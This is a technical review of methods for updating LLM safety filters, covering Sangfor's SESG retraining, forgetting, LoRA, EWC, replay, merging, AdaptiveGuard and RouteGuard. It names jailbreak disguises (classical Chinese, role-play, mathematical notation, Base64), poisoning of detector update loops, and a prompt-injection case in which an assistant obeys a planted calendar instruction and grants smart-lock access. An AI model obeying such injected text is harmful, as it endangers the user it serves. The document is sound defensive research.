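Sangfor, a security company in Shenzhen, has repeatedly retrained a commercial filter and published its scores on old and new threats after each round. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the retraining system, called Self-Evolving Safety Guardrails (SESG). Several of the researchers work at Sangfor. The filter has 1.7 billion parameters, and its first version, v0, was trained on about 200,000 records, mostly in Chinese and English.

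A round starts when staff confirm something the filter gets wrong. This may be a new jailbreak technique, which disguises a familiar kind of harm, or a new harm category, which the filter never learned about. Staff find techniques through customers, their own attack exercises, research papers and security forums. They learn of most new categories from customers, such as a bank that noticed requests for help with gambling. SESG also searches for new categories by measuring each request's average distance from its ten nearest training examples. If 30 or more unusually distant requests form a cluster, staff look at what they have in common.

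Staff then describe the problem, state what does and doesn't count as harmful, and attach at least 30 examples. This takes about two hours and is normally the only human work in the round. A group of language models then uses this material to write about 4,000 training examples. Half are harmful and half are harmless, and usually half are in Chinese and half in English.

For a new technique, a model works out the rewriting rules behind the examples, then applies them to plain requests from a pool of more than 50,000 harmful and 50,000 harmless ones. Each rewritten request keeps the label of the original, so the label doesn't depend on a model's judgement of a disguised text. A new category has no such originals, so the models imitate the 30 examples while varying the subject and wording.

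SESG then checks the labels. A general question such as "is this harmful?" works badly because a betting guide and a warning against gambling can share most of their words, so SESG turns the staff's description into separate instructions for each label. It checks examples labelled harmful for signs that they are really education or criticism, and examples labelled harmless for practical betting advice presented as analysis. It also checks that a batch for a new technique covers all ten of Sangfor's harm categories. Faulty examples go back for repair.

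The same description guides both the writing and the checking, which is the weakness of this arrangement. If staff draw the line in the wrong place, the generated examples will repeat the mistake and still pass the checks.

### Harmless examples that resemble harmful ones

If a batch on gambling contains 2,000 harmful examples and 2,000 harmless ones about cooking and travel, a filter could label all 4,000 correctly by flagging every text that mentions betting. Because training rewards correct labels, it would do little to improve this rule, and the filter would block a bank employee asking how to detect illegal betting payments. If the harmless examples are also about gambling, the same rule mislabels all 2,000 of them. The filter can then reduce its errors only by learning how requests for betting advice differ from other questions about gambling.

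This is why the harmless half of SESG's batches for new categories consists entirely of near-boundary benign examples. In one pair, the harmful example is a question about which betting system for a dice game is more scientific, and the harmless example is a question about how financial institutions can detect illegal flows of money. In the batch on dangerous safety advice, a harmful and a harmless example might both contain instructions for dealing with a gas leak, written in the same confident tone, but only the harmless example's instructions would keep the reader safe.

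A filter trained on examples of a new jailbreak technique may learn to flag the style of the requests instead of their harmful content. Sangfor's staff had seen attackers rewrite harmful requests in classical Chinese, ask the model to play a role, or express a request in mathematical notation. If only harmful training examples used classical Chinese, the filter could learn to treat all classical Chinese as harmful. SESG therefore rewrites harmless requests in the same style. Most of these are ordinary, but 20 to 30% are close to the boundary between harmless and harmful. Without them, the filter could learn to flag classical Chinese whenever it contains an alarming word.

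The old filter's results on role-play suggest this problem is real. It flagged 66.87% of the harmless role-play requests in the test, which included one that asked the model to play a Roman fire chief ordering an evacuation. After training on harmful and harmless role-play together, the filter flagged 1.71%. Ming and colleagues didn't train a version with unrelated harmless examples for comparison, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement came from using harmless examples near the boundary.

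Sharma and colleagues approached the same problem by writing down harmless categories alongside harmful ones and generating examples of both. They also trained on a fixed set of harmless queries written by a contractor.

### Selecting examples by the filter's errors

SESG doesn't train on the whole batch. It first runs the deployed filter eight times on each example, with some randomness in the output, and records its verdicts and its average confidence in them. An example is

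hard if the filter makes at least one error in eight runs, or if its average confidence is at most 0.8,

and easy otherwise. This is a demanding standard. If the filter judges an example correctly 95% of the time, the chance of at least one error in eight independent runs is 1 − 0.95⁸, or about 34%.

SESG keeps every hard example. It then adds easy examples in proportion to the number of hard ones with the same label:

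- on the label that the filter handles worse, easy examples equal to 25% of the hard ones
- on the label that it handles better, easy examples equal to 50% of the hard ones.

On gambling, the old filter mostly erred by letting harmful requests through. The batch had 2,080 hard examples, and the paper's totals imply that about 1,520 were harmful and 560 harmless. SESG would then add 380 easy harmful examples and 280 easy harmless ones, for a total of 1,900 harmful and 840 harmless. Harmful examples still outnumber harmless ones because SESG concentrates on what the filter gets wrong, but adding easy harmless examples at a higher rate limits the imbalance. Across the six threats in the paper, SESG kept 50–70% of each batch.

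Ming and colleagues tested this rule on gambling and on role-play, where the old filter had the opposite problem of blocking too much. They compared the rule with keeping the whole batch, keeping only the hard examples, and swapping the two rates.

| | Gambling: detection rate | Gambling: false-positive rate | Role-play: detection rate | Role-play: false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v0, before training on the threat | 42.58% | 17.79% | 97.38% | 66.87% |
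| Whole batch | 96.92% | 2.01% | 97.62% | 1.40% |
| Hard examples only | 89.92% | 8.77% | 89.37% | 3.11% |
| Rates swapped | 96.64% | 8.02% | 95.32% | 1.40% |
| SESG's rates | 98.88% | 1.50% | 97.70% | 1.71% |

Training on hard examples alone made both kinds of error more common on both threats. But F1 on role-play probably fell less than the paper states. The paper reports 89.37, which is identical to the detection rate, while the two error rates imply about 93.6.

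Swapping the rates made the filter worse in the ways one would expect. On gambling, the swap added easy harmful examples, and the filter flagged 32 of the 399 harmless test requests instead of 6. On role-play, it added easy harmless examples, and the filter missed about twice as many harmful requests as with SESG's rates.

The case for selecting examples at all is weaker. Compared with training on the whole batch, SESG's selection caught seven more of the 357 harmful gambling requests and wrongly flagged two fewer harmless ones, but its F1 score on role-play was very slightly lower. Differences this small could come from chance in a single training run. The selection used only 2,740 and 2,235 examples instead of 4,000, but removing one or two thousand examples makes little difference if the filter retrains on some 200,000 old records anyway. A developer who is able to train on the whole batch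 could reasonably do so.

Piet and colleagues also found that training only on difficult cases is risky. When they retrained their detector each week on just the half of the data it was least certain about, detection at a 1% false-positive rate fell from 99.8% to 97.8%, slightly below the 98.0% of the detector they never retrained. The labels came from the detector itself and are most likely to be wrong on uncertain cases, so the cause may differ from Sangfor's.

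### Retraining and the release rule

SESG adds the selected examples to those kept from earlier rounds and trains a new filter on the combined set, starting from the base model, Qwen3-1.7B, and adjusting all of its weights. (The paper's overview describes the deployed filter as the starting point, but its detailed method and training settings both specify the base model.) If a round produces a bad filter, Sangfor can discard it without any damage carrying over into the next version's weights.

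The original records seem to stay in the training set, though the paper doesn't state this explicitly. If they do, the six rounds together added between 12,000 and 17,000 examples to about 200,000, and the old examples outnumber the new ones by more than ten to one.

Mo and colleagues argue that full retraining takes too many resources and that updating a filter's existing weights instead causes forgetting. Full retraining looks manageable for a filter the size of Sangfor's. The training run takes about six hours on eight H100 graphics processors, and a whole round takes about 16 hours, or 24 if the new filter needs repair. Ming and colleagues put the previous manual process at 40 to 90 hours. A much larger filter would take more resources to retrain, and the training set grows with every round.

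After training, SESG measures F1 on the new threat and on the earlier ones, and chooses what to do next:

- If F1 on the new threat is below 90, it generates new training data.
- If F1 on the new threat is at least 95, and no earlier threat has lost more than 5 points since the previous version, it deploys the filter.
- Otherwise it repairs the filter.

The repair uses GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a form of reinforcement learning. The filter produces eight answers for each training example, and training reinforces those that score better than the others. The scoring penalizes a missed harmful text more than a false positive, and examples that the filter keeps getting wrong carry more weight. The repair uses all the accumulated data, so it is another form of replay. If the repaired filter still fails the rule, SESG generates data again, and after a second failure staff take over.

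Between April and June 2026, Sangfor needed to add 15 threats. SESG handled 14 of them, and staff took over the remaining one, an attack in a language with little training data. Before SESG, the company managed to add three or four a month.

### Six rounds of updates

Ming and colleagues report detailed results for six of the threats. The table gives the F1 score for each threat before any updates, after the round that added it, and after all six rounds.

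| Threat, in the order added | v0 | After its own round | v6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical Chinese rewriting | 72.68 | 96.65 | 96.24 |
| Territorial misinformation | 21.56 | 98.98 | 99.12 |
| Dangerous safety advice | 60.96 | 99.21 | 99.22 |
| Help with gambling | 52.42 | 98.61 | 98.20 |
| Role-play | 84.13 | 98.44 | 97.87 |
| Mathematical notation | 57.95 | 97.00 | 97.00 |

All six improved greatly, and none of the first five had lost more than 0.6 points by the end. The filter also had to keep its general abilities, which the researchers tracked on six public benchmarks in English and Chinese:

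| Benchmark | v0 | Lowest later score | v6 | Change from v0 to v6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis | 86.29 | 86.26 (v5) | 88.46 | +2.17 |
| Aegis 2.0 | 86.52 | 85.82 (v2) | 86.60 | +0.08 |
| XSTest | 79.74 | 80.86 (v2) | 82.68 | +2.94 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 77.00 | 73.76 (v4) | 76.76 | −0.24 |
| CHi-S | 88.54 | 88.54 (v2) | 91.55 | +3.01 |
| S-Eval | 93.72 | 91.11 (v2) | 94.70 | +0.98 |

Five of the six scores rose, and the sixth ended almost where it began. The OpenAI Moderation score fell from 77.75 to 73.76 in the round that added gambling, then recovered to 76.95 in the next. Each version starts again from the base model, so a drop like this doesn't carry over to the next version's weights. Chance may explain part of the drop, but the researchers report no repeated training runs that would show how much the scores vary.

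The result also held for other base models, which is the best evidence for it. Ming and colleagues repeated all six rounds with three other models, ranging from 2 to 8 billion parameters. The final F1 was above 95 on every new threat. Of the 18 scores on general benchmarks, 12 rose and 6 fell, and the largest drop was 1.68 points. If replay had protected the first filter only by luck, at least one of these repetitions would probably have shown a larger loss. However, the repetitions used the same data and tests, so they can't reveal a problem with the tests.

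### What the averages and the rule can miss

The researchers also tested the filter on three published attacks that resemble the techniques it had learned. These sets contain only harmful prompts, so there can be no false positives and F1 looks better than the detection rate. With a detection rate *r*,

F1 = 2*r* ÷ (1 + *r*).

For one of these attacks, which uses formal logic, the final F1 of 92.36 therefore corresponds to a detection rate of about 86%. That is a large improvement on v0's 56%, but the filter still missed 71 of 500 prompts.

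Another set uses classical Chinese. Judging from the scores, the filter caught 443 of its 500 prompts after the first round, 423 after the second, 474 after the third and 435 after the fifth. Between the third and fifth rounds, the detection rate fell by almost 8 points, but F1 fell by only 4.3. The score on Sangfor's own classical Chinese test hardly changed. The filter's robustness to a technique it had already learned therefore varied more than the main results suggest, and the release rule would have accepted each of these changes.

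The rule permits much greater losses. It compares each version only with the one before, so an earlier threat can lose up to 5 points in every round. Classical Chinese rewriting reached 96.65 in the first round. Five losses of 5 points would have brought it down to 71.65, below its score before Sangfor added it. Nothing like this happened, but a developer could prevent it by also setting a fixed minimum for each threat, or by comparing each new version with the best earlier score.

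The stated rule also doesn't cover the general benchmarks, so Sangfor could release v4 despite the drop on OpenAI Moderation. That drop was within the same 5-point limit anyway.

Replay didn't entirely prevent forgetting in the fifth round. After ordinary retraining, F1 on each of the four earlier threats was 1.5 to 2.0 points lower than with v4. SESG repaired the filter only because F1 on role-play, the new threat, was 93.46, below the required 95. If it had been two points higher, SESG would have deployed the filter with all four losses. The repair raised F1 on role-play to 98.44 and recovered most or all of the loss on each earlier threat.

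But the repair also lowered F1 on mathematical notation, an attack the filter hadn't yet learned, from 73.19 to 68.67. The filter had apparently improved on this attack without training on it, and the repair removed much of that gain. The next round fixed the problem, but a developer can't usually know which untrained attack will come next. In the first round, the repair raised F1 on dangerous safety advice, another threat the filter hadn't yet learned, from 69.35 to 71.29. Two cases are too few to tell whether this kind of repair generally weakens a filter against attacks it hasn't seen.

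Sangfor built the filter, chose which six of the 15 threats to report, and collected the six main test sets. It has published those test sets and the three sets of reproduced attacks, so other researchers can test their own filters. The comparison with other companies' filters needs particular care. On territorial misinformation, none of them scored above 28, including AdaptiveGuard, the one competitor that also learns after release. But a typical harmful example is a question about hot pot in Chongqing that refers in passing to the city as part of South Korea. Many filters have no policy against such statements, so a low score may only mean that their developers chose not to block them.

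Even the strong results on gambling leave open how the filter performs in daily use. With a detection rate of 98.88% and a false-positive rate of 1.50%, suppose that 1 request in 1,000 is harmful. Among a million requests, the filter catches 989 of the 1,000 harmful ones and flags 14,985 of the 999,000 harmless ones. Its precision is

989 ÷ (989 + 14,985) ≈ 6%,

so it blocks about fifteen harmless requests for every harmful one, although its F1 in the test was 98.61. The false-positive rate rests on only 6 errors in 399 requests, and the 95% interval runs from about 0.7% to 3.2%. Precision could then be anywhere between 3% and 12%.

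The false-positive rate on ordinary traffic may also be very different, because of how Sangfor chose the harmless test items. Many were requests that the deployed filter had wrongly flagged, and staff wrote others to be close to the boundary. If only 1% of harmless traffic resembled these items and the filter never flagged the rest, the overall false-positive rate would be 0.015% and precision about 87%. But the filter also screens for every other kind of harm, and each could add false positives. Ming and colleagues don't report a false-positive rate for a random sample of customers' requests, so it isn't possible to tell which figure is closer to the truth.

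## Updating the existing filter in small steps

A developer who wants to retrain a filter from scratch needs the old examples, but may not have them. Anyone can download and adapt Llama Guard's weights, but they don't come with the labelled examples Meta used for training. A company that trains on customers' conversations may have promised to delete them after a few months. In both cases, the developer can instead adjust the deployed weights using new examples.

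Small adjustments are also quick. *AdaptiveGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) reports updating a small filter on one new prompt in 0.6 seconds with 1.3 GB of memory, while Sangfor's full training run took about six hours. This speed matters less when the filter is tiny. Yang and colleagues had trained theirs on all its original data in 1.5 hours on a single consumer graphics card, so they could have retrained it fully every night.

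### How new examples change old verdicts

Suppose a filter checks each text for only two features. It adds 3 points for a mention of extremism and 1 point for a request to help spread it, subtracts 2 points from every text, and flags any text that scores above zero. A lawyer's question about whether an extremist slogan is legal scores 3 − 2 = 1, so the filter wrongly flags it.

Suppose the developer now trains the filter only on lawyers' questions like this one, all labelled harmless. We can write a text as a list of numbers *x*, with a 1 for each feature it has, a 0 for each it lacks, and a final 1 for the constant. If the filter gives the text a probability *p* of being harmful, and the right label is *y* (1 for harmful, 0 for harmless), a training step of size *η* changes the weights by

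Δ*w* = *η*(*y* − *p*)*x*.

The score of any other text *x*′ then changes by

Δ*s*(*x*′) = *η*(*y* − *p*)(*x* · *x*′),

where *x* · *x*′ is the number of features the two texts share, counting the constant. A request for help writing extremist slogans shares the mention of extremism and the constant with the lawyer's question. Each step therefore lowers its score by exactly as much as it lowers the lawyer's. A question about cooking shares only the constant, so its score falls half as fast. By the time the lawyer's question has dropped to −2, the scores look like this:

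| Text | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyer's question about a slogan | 1 (flagged) | −2 (passed) |
| Request for help writing slogans | 2 (flagged) | −1 (passed) |
| Question about cooking | −2 (passed) | −3.5 (passed) |

The filter no longer protects against the harmful request, even though every label in the training data was correct. A test on ordinary harmless traffic would not reveal this problem.

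The weight for requesting help stayed at 1 because none of the lawyers' questions had that feature. If the training data had also included the harmful request, training would have raised this weight. With a weight of 5, the harmful request would score 3 and the lawyer's question would still score −2. With a weight of 1, the harmful request always scores one point more than the lawyer's question, so the filter gets both right only if training stops while the lawyer's question scores between −1 and 0. A real filter has thousands of features, and training changes the features as well as their weights, but the filter is still most likely to start misclassifying old examples that have a lot in common with the new ones.

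### Filters that got worse after fine-tuning

McCloskey and Cohen reported forgetting in neural networks in 1989, according to *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach* (2026). In *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026) tested for it in three open safety filters: IBM's Granite Guardian, Meta's Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard. They fine-tuned each on 2,000 random examples from Alpaca, a public collection of harmless instructions and answers. On 20 harmful prompts, Granite Guardian's refusal rate fell from 85% to 0% and WildGuard's from 35% to 5%, while Llama Guard 3's rose from 5% to 15%.

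These refusal rates are hard to interpret because the researchers counted refusals by searching the output for keywords, while a filter is meant to output a label and doesn't need to refuse in words. Llama Guard's refusal rate started at 5%, but its 8-billion-parameter version caught 72% of plain harmful prompts in a test by Yang and colleagues, which suggests that the keyword search missed most of its correct verdicts.

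Granite Guardian's collapse may also be due to a numerical fault rather than forgetting. After fine-tuning, the measured distance between its internal states for harmful and harmless prompts was exactly 0.00, as were three other measures of those states. A fault that set the states to zero would produce the same pattern.

WildGuard gives better evidence. On four public collections of harmful prompts, with Llama Guard 3 as the judge, the share of successful attacks rose from 9.2% to 17.1%. These percentages are consistent with an increase from 36 to 67 successes on 392 prompts, which is too large to blame on chance, and the rate rose in all four collections. But Alpaca teaches a model to follow instructions rather than to label texts, so the experiment resembles a careless adaptation more than a normal filter update.

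Training on relevant but narrow data can also damage a filter. When Mo and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3Guard on one harm domain after another, it got worse at naming the right harm category. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) notes that harmless fine-tuning sometimes does its full damage to a main model's refusals within 100 examples. It's unclear whether filters are equally fragile, because a filter only has to choose a label, while a main model has to start a refusal and keep it up.

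### Changing fewer weights, or changing them less

LoRA restricts the form an update can take. For a weight matrix *W* with *d* rows and *k* columns, it leaves *W* fixed and trains two narrow matrices, *B* (*d* × *r*) and *A* (*r* × *k*):

*W*′ = *W* + (*α* ÷ *r*)*BA*.

The rank *r* is a small number, and *α* is a constant that scales the change. With *r* = 8, the rank that Hossain and colleagues used, and a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, *A* and *B* together hold 65,536 numbers, 0.4% of the 16.8 million in *W*, so training needs much less memory. If the update turns out badly, the developer can remove *BA* to restore the old filter exactly.

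But freezing *W* doesn't stop the filter's verdicts from changing. When an old prompt reaches this layer as *x*, the layer now computes *Wx* + (*α* ÷ *r*)*BAx*, and training on new examples does nothing to keep the added term small. Hossain and colleagues used LoRA for all their fine-tuning, and WildGuard still lost protection.

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) works on the size of the change instead. It adds a penalty for moving weights that mattered before, so that training minimizes

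*L*(*θ*) = *L*_new(*θ*) + (*λ* ÷ 2) Σᵢ *F*ᵢ(*θ*ᵢ − *θ*ᵢ,old)².

*L*_new is the error on the new examples, and *λ* sets the strength of the penalty. *F*ᵢ, the Fisher information, estimates how sensitive the old predictions are to weight *i*. The developer calculates it by averaging the squared gradient for that weight over old examples, and can then delete the examples. This makes EWC useful when a contract or privacy law forbids keeping them, as long as the developer calculates *F*ᵢ before they have to be deleted.

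In the extremism example, the penalty could stop the score of the lawyer's question somewhere between −1 and 0, where the filter classifies both texts correctly. It couldn't raise the weight for requesting help, because it only pulls weights back towards their old values. EWC can therefore preserve a distinction the filter already makes but can't sharpen it.

*Unforgotten Safety* (Alssum, Itani and colleagues, 2025) tested EWC on main models rather than filters. Hossain and colleagues didn't try it on their filters, on the grounds that it acts on the original weights, which LoRA freezes. That seems too strict, since a developer could penalize the change *BA* itself. The method they tried instead keeps 80 prompts, half of them harmful and some of them repeats, and penalizes changes in the filter's internal states for these prompts. The penalty applies only to the 32 directions in each layer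 that best separate harmful prompts from harmless ones.

With this penalty, attacks on WildGuard succeeded on about 14 of the 392 prompts (3.6%), compared with 36 before any fine-tuning. Granite Guardian refused 75% of its 20 prompts instead of none. However, the researchers give no false-positive rate, so WildGuard may simply have become stricter about everything. They also give no results for the task the fine-tuning was meant to teach, so the penalty may have protected the filter by preventing it from learning much.

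Attack success on WildGuard rose from 0% to 10% in one category, physical harm. Hossain and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of physical-harm prompts among the 80 stored prompts. The category seems to have had only ten test prompts, so the rise was probably a single failure. Their explanation still makes sense, because a penalty based on stored prompts can protect against only the kinds of harm those prompts represent.

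### Keeping a few old examples

A developer who can keep a few hundred old examples can mix them into every update. In the extremism example, even one harmful request would help, because it would increase the weight that the lawyers' questions don't change. This small-scale replay can help the filter distinguish old examples from new ones, which EWC can't do.

Dark experience replay (DER) stores the old model's raw output *z* along with each example and minimizes

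*L*(*θ*) = *L*_new(*θ*) + *λ* × the average of ‖*f*_θ(*x*) − *z*‖² over the stored examples,

where *f*_θ(*x*) is the output of the model in training. A label records only that a text is harmful, while the old output also records how strongly the old model leaned that way. For a filter, this should keep scores near their old values, so that the old threshold goes on working. It would also preserve the old filter's mistakes, unless the developer removes them from the store.

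Alssum and colleagues compared DER with EWC, a form of weight merging and several other methods. They fine-tuned safety-trained versions of Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2B on mathematics, sentiment and code. All the methods led to fewer successful attacks than ordinary fine-tuning, and DER did best. *COPA* (2026) combines a small trainable adapter with a replay store that favours examples the model still gets wrong, and trains on one type of prompt injection after another. Both projects tested the model being attacked, not a separate filter. The closest evidence for filters comes from Sangfor's full replay and Hossain and colleagues' experiment with 80 stored prompts, but neither shows how many old examples are enough.

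If no old examples remain, the developer can still use the old filter as a reference. Learning without forgetting, another method that Alssum and colleagues tested, penalizes the new model for departing from the old model's internal states on the new training data. But developers usually pick new examples because the old filter gets them wrong, so the penalty could preserve those errors. Applying it to a sample of current traffic that the old filter has scored might work better, although such a sample would contain very few harmful requests.

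### Averaging the old and new weights

A developer can also let the filter forget, then mix the old weights back in:

*θ*_merged = (1 − *m*)*θ*_old + *mθ*_new.

With *m* = 0.5, this is the plain average of each weight, which *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) describes as the most basic form of merging. In the extremism example, the merged filter gives the harmful request a score of 0.5 and the lawyer's question −0.5, so it classifies both correctly, but by a small margin.

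That works neatly because the example is linear. In a neural network, averaging the weights doesn't average the scores, and the merged model can behave unlike either of the original models. Merging has at least worked on chat models. *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* (2024) merged the weights from before and after fine-tuning and restored safety without any extra safety data.

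O'Neill, Subramanian and colleagues at DynamoAI, which sells guardrails, tested merging on safety filters in *Unified Multi-Task Learning & Model Fusion for Efficient Language Model Guardrailing* (2025). They merged filters trained for a single policy with filters trained on many policies, tried up to 50 combinations, and kept the one with the best F1 on a validation set. Merging raised the multi-policy filter's average F1 from 90.48 to 90.76 on seven public datasets and from 88.54 to 89.52 on four of the company's own.

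These gains are small, and they seem to depend on the search. On the three public datasets for which the paper reports averaging without the search, the merged filter scored slightly below the multi-policy filter alone. O'Neill and colleagues also didn't merge an old version of a filter with its update, so their results don't show whether merging brings back a forgotten ability. A developer can test this without further training by trying several values of *m*. The final test should then use items that weren't used to choose *m*.

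### AdaptiveGuard

Yang and colleagues built AdaptiveGuard, which combines LoRA updates with an automatic signal for when to make them. They worked with Transurban, a toll-road operator whose customer assistant runs on a large language model. In a preliminary test, Llama Guard detected 72% of 100 plain harmful prompts. When the researchers disguised the same prompts, it detected 50% with one disguise, 20% with another, and 12% when the prompts were in Base64, an encoding that turns text into strings of letters and digits.

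Their own filter is a version of GPT-2 with 137 million parameters. They trained it on 12,233 harmful and 6,905 harmless prompts, all shorter than 100 characters. They also used 17,176 jailbreak prompts in training, but only to help the filter tell unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones.

To decide whether a new prompt is unfamiliar, the system takes the filter's internal representation of it, *f*(*x*), and measures how far this lies from the average representation *μ*_c of each class *c*, harmful and harmless. It uses the Mahalanobis distance:

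*d*_c(*x*) = √[(*f*(*x*) − *μ*_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*f*(*x*) − *μ*_c)].

Here Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how familiar prompts vary. Multiplying by its inverse gives more weight to deviations in directions where familiar prompts vary little. The system classifies a prompt as unfamiliar, or out-of-distribution, if its distance to the nearer class is greater than 99% of the distances in the training data.

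Yang and colleagues tested this on 954 ordinary prompts and 1,050 jailbreaks, 105 from each of ten types, including role-play templates, ciphers, code and translation into Zulu. The detector reached an F1 of 96.1, with 95.5% recall and 96.8% precision, which implies that it flagged about 33 ordinary prompts (3.5%) as unfamiliar. Differences in length may have made detection easier, because the prompts familiar to the filter were very short, while many jailbreaks wrap the request in a long template.

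For each type of attack, the researchers set aside 50 jailbreaks as a test. From the rest, they gave AdaptiveGuard the ones its detector had caught, one at a time, and made a LoRA update after each. AdaptiveGuard reached its best detection rate after a median of 2 updates, though the slowest type took 38. Llama Guard took a median of 4 with the same procedure. After the updates, AdaptiveGuard caught 99% of the test jailbreaks on average, and at least 90% of every type. On the 954 familiar prompts, its median F1 was 85.2 with LoRA and 80.0 when the researchers updated all the weights instead.

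This looks like fast learning with little forgetting, but the updates and the detection tests contained only harmful prompts. A filter that flagged everything would also catch 100% of the jailbreaks. The familiar prompts are the only check against this, and 640 of those 954 were harmful. A filter that flagged all of them would score

F1 = 2 × 640 ÷ (640 + 954) = 80.3.

Full fine-tuning scored an F1 of 80.0. The paper doesn't state which class it treats as positive, but if it is the harmful class, a filter that flagged every prompt would score at least as well. The filter may have lost almost all its ability to recognize harmless prompts, which is much worse than a five-point drop suggests.

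LoRA did better, but it's unclear by how much. On the same assumption, an F1 of 85.2 could come from a filter that catches 80% of the harmful prompts and flags 16% of the harmless ones, or from one that catches 90% and flags 43%. It is more reassuring that the score moved by at most 0.4 points during the updates, so LoRA seems to have barely changed the filter's overall performance on ordinary text.

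However, the filter could have achieved these results by learning to treat any odd format as harmful. It would then catch all ten attacks and keep its F1 on ordinary text, but it would also block a harmless question in Zulu. The speed of learning fits this explanation. The filter's original training had already taught it to separate jailbreaks from familiar prompts, so one or two examples may have been enough for it to label anything unfamiliar as harmful. Testing it on harmless prompts in the same ten formats, like those in Sangfor's role-play test, would show whether it did.

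Yang and colleagues also updated a single filter on all ten attacks in turn, without resetting it. It caught 100% of the test jailbreaks of every type, or 98% on average when they stopped training on each attack once detection reached 95%. They conclude that the filter retains what it learned from earlier attacks, but they tested each attack right after updating the filter on it. To measure retention, they would have had to retest the first nine attacks after the tenth update. They would also have had to include harmless prompts, because a filter that flags every odd format would otherwise pass the test.

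### Deciding when to update

Distance helps detect attacks with an unusual form, but new kinds of harm are often expressed in ordinary language. In Ming and colleagues' comparison, AdaptiveGuard's detector did not trigger on two of the three new harm categories.

The detector also raises false alarms. If it flagged 3.5% of ordinary requests as unfamiliar, a service with a million requests a day would get about 35,000 false alarms a day. AdaptiveGuard trains in response to each unfamiliar prompt, and the paper describes no check on whether the prompt is harmful. This made no difference in the experiments, because every prompt used for an update was a jailbreak. In a live service, the same procedure could teach the filter to block customers who write in a new language or paste in computer code.

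An attacker could cause such mistakes deliberately. Shire and Kim cite earlier work in which researchers poisoned the update loop of jailbreak detectors by corrupting the data the detectors learn from. Ming and colleagues give this risk as one reason Sangfor's staff still confirm each new threat before a round of training starts.

It seems safer to collect unfamiliar prompts, have people label them, and update the filter in batches. This also leaves time to check the threshold and rerun the regression set. Shire and Kim add that resetting a threshold on stored harmless prompts restores the false-positive rate only if those prompts come from the same population as the validation prompts. Last year's chats may therefore be a poor basis for setting the threshold on a service that now mostly handles code.

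Testing then takes much longer than training. AdaptiveGuard takes 0.01 seconds per prompt, so running 47,000 harmless prompts takes about eight minutes. Updating the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard took about two seconds, but it needed 1.1 seconds per prompt on the same task, so running the 47,000 prompts one at a time would take over 14 hours.

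## Adding a specialist filter or a written rule and leaving the trained filter alone

Both kinds of retraining described so far change the weights that produce the old filter's verdicts. A developer can instead leave those weights alone and run a second filter that covers only the new kind of harm. If both filters check every request and the service blocks whatever either one flags, it still blocks everything the old filter flags.

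The price is a higher false-positive rate. If *k* filters each flag a share *p* of harmless requests and make their mistakes independently, together they flag

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

Five filters that each flag 0.5% of harmless requests would together flag about 2.5%. In the earlier example of a million requests, the number wrongly blocked would rise from about 5,000 to about 25,000. Keeping the total at 0.5% would require each filter to flag only about 0.1%. Real filters often flag the same harmless requests because they react to the same alarming words. This overlap makes the total smaller, but it can't fall below the rate of the filter that flags the most. A second filter also can't reduce the number of harmless requests the service refuses, because it can only add flags.

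### A router and five experts

One way to limit the false positives is to consult a specialist only when a request seems to fall within its field. Mo and colleagues built a system called RouteGuard that does this with five experts, each a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard fine-tuned on one domain:

- agent safety, such as an AI agent deleting emails without permission
- cyberattacks, copyright violations and leaks of sensitive information
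- physical harm, including weapons, drugs, self-harm and abuse
- non-violent misconduct
- social risks, such as hate speech, sexual content and misinformation.

The paper lists an expert for only 14 of GuardZoo's 15 categories, leaving out terrorism and organized crime. This may only be an error in the list, but a developer who divides harm into domains has to check for gaps like this.

The router is another fine-tuned Qwen3Guard, with 0.6, 4 or 8 billion parameters. It reads each conversation first and writes a list of domains. In one GuardZoo conversation, an assistant opens a calendar entry containing a planted instruction and obeys it by giving someone permanent access to the user's smart lock. The human labels cover agent safety, cyberattack and non-violent misconduct, so the router should list those three domains. The expert for each listed domain then names the categories it finds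 or answers "none", and the system combines the answers. If the router writes an empty list, the conversation passes without being checked by any expert.

Mo and colleagues trained each expert to answer "none" to texts that are harmful only in another domain. This stops the experts from flagging each other's material, but it also means that harmful text can get through when the router picks the wrong expert. For example, if the router sends a cyberattack only to the expert on social risks, that expert's correct answer is "none".

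### How much the experts add

The fairest comparison is with single Qwen3Guard filters that Mo and colleagues fine-tuned on the same data. The table shows results on familiar sources. Category F1 measures how well a system identifies the type of harm, counting all categories equally.

| | Accuracy, harmful or harmless | F1, harmful | Category F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single filter, 0.6B | 87.41% | 89.81 | 62.65 |
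| RouteGuard, 0.6B router | 86.28% | 88.67 | 67.76 |
| Single filter, 4B | 89.17% | 91.38 | 69.93 |
| RouteGuard, 4B router | 89.21% | 91.45 | 70.24 |
| Single filter, 8B | 88.99% | 91.26 | 70.54 |
| RouteGuard, 8B router | 89.19% | 91.48 | 70.99 |

The experts add almost nothing here to the accuracy of blocking decisions. RouteGuard beat the most accurate single filter, which has 4 billion parameters, by only 0.04 points, or two conversations out of about 5,160. With the smallest router, RouteGuard was less accurate than the single filter, though much better at naming the category.

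The results on the two sources held out of training look more impressive. RouteGuard with an 8-billion-parameter router scored an F1 of 66.33 there, well above the 36.94 to which the single Qwen3Guard of the same size had fallen. We can also work out how many harmful conversations each system caught. If a system makes *E* errors in total and F1 is a fraction between 0 and 1, the number caught is

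*E* × F1 ÷ (2 × (1 − F1)).

| On 6,663 held-out conversations | Accuracy | F1, harmful | Harmful conversations caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single Qwen3Guard, 8B | 81.45% | 36.94 | about 360 |
| Single Llama Guard 3, 8B | 84.77% | 66.11 | about 990 |
| RouteGuard, 8B router | 87.09% | 66.33 | about 850 |

RouteGuard caught more than twice as many harmful conversations as the single filter built from the same model. Llama Guard 3 caught about 140 more than RouteGuard but also produced about 300 more false positives, a difference that barely shows in their F1 scores. The choice of base model mattered at least as much as the division into experts.

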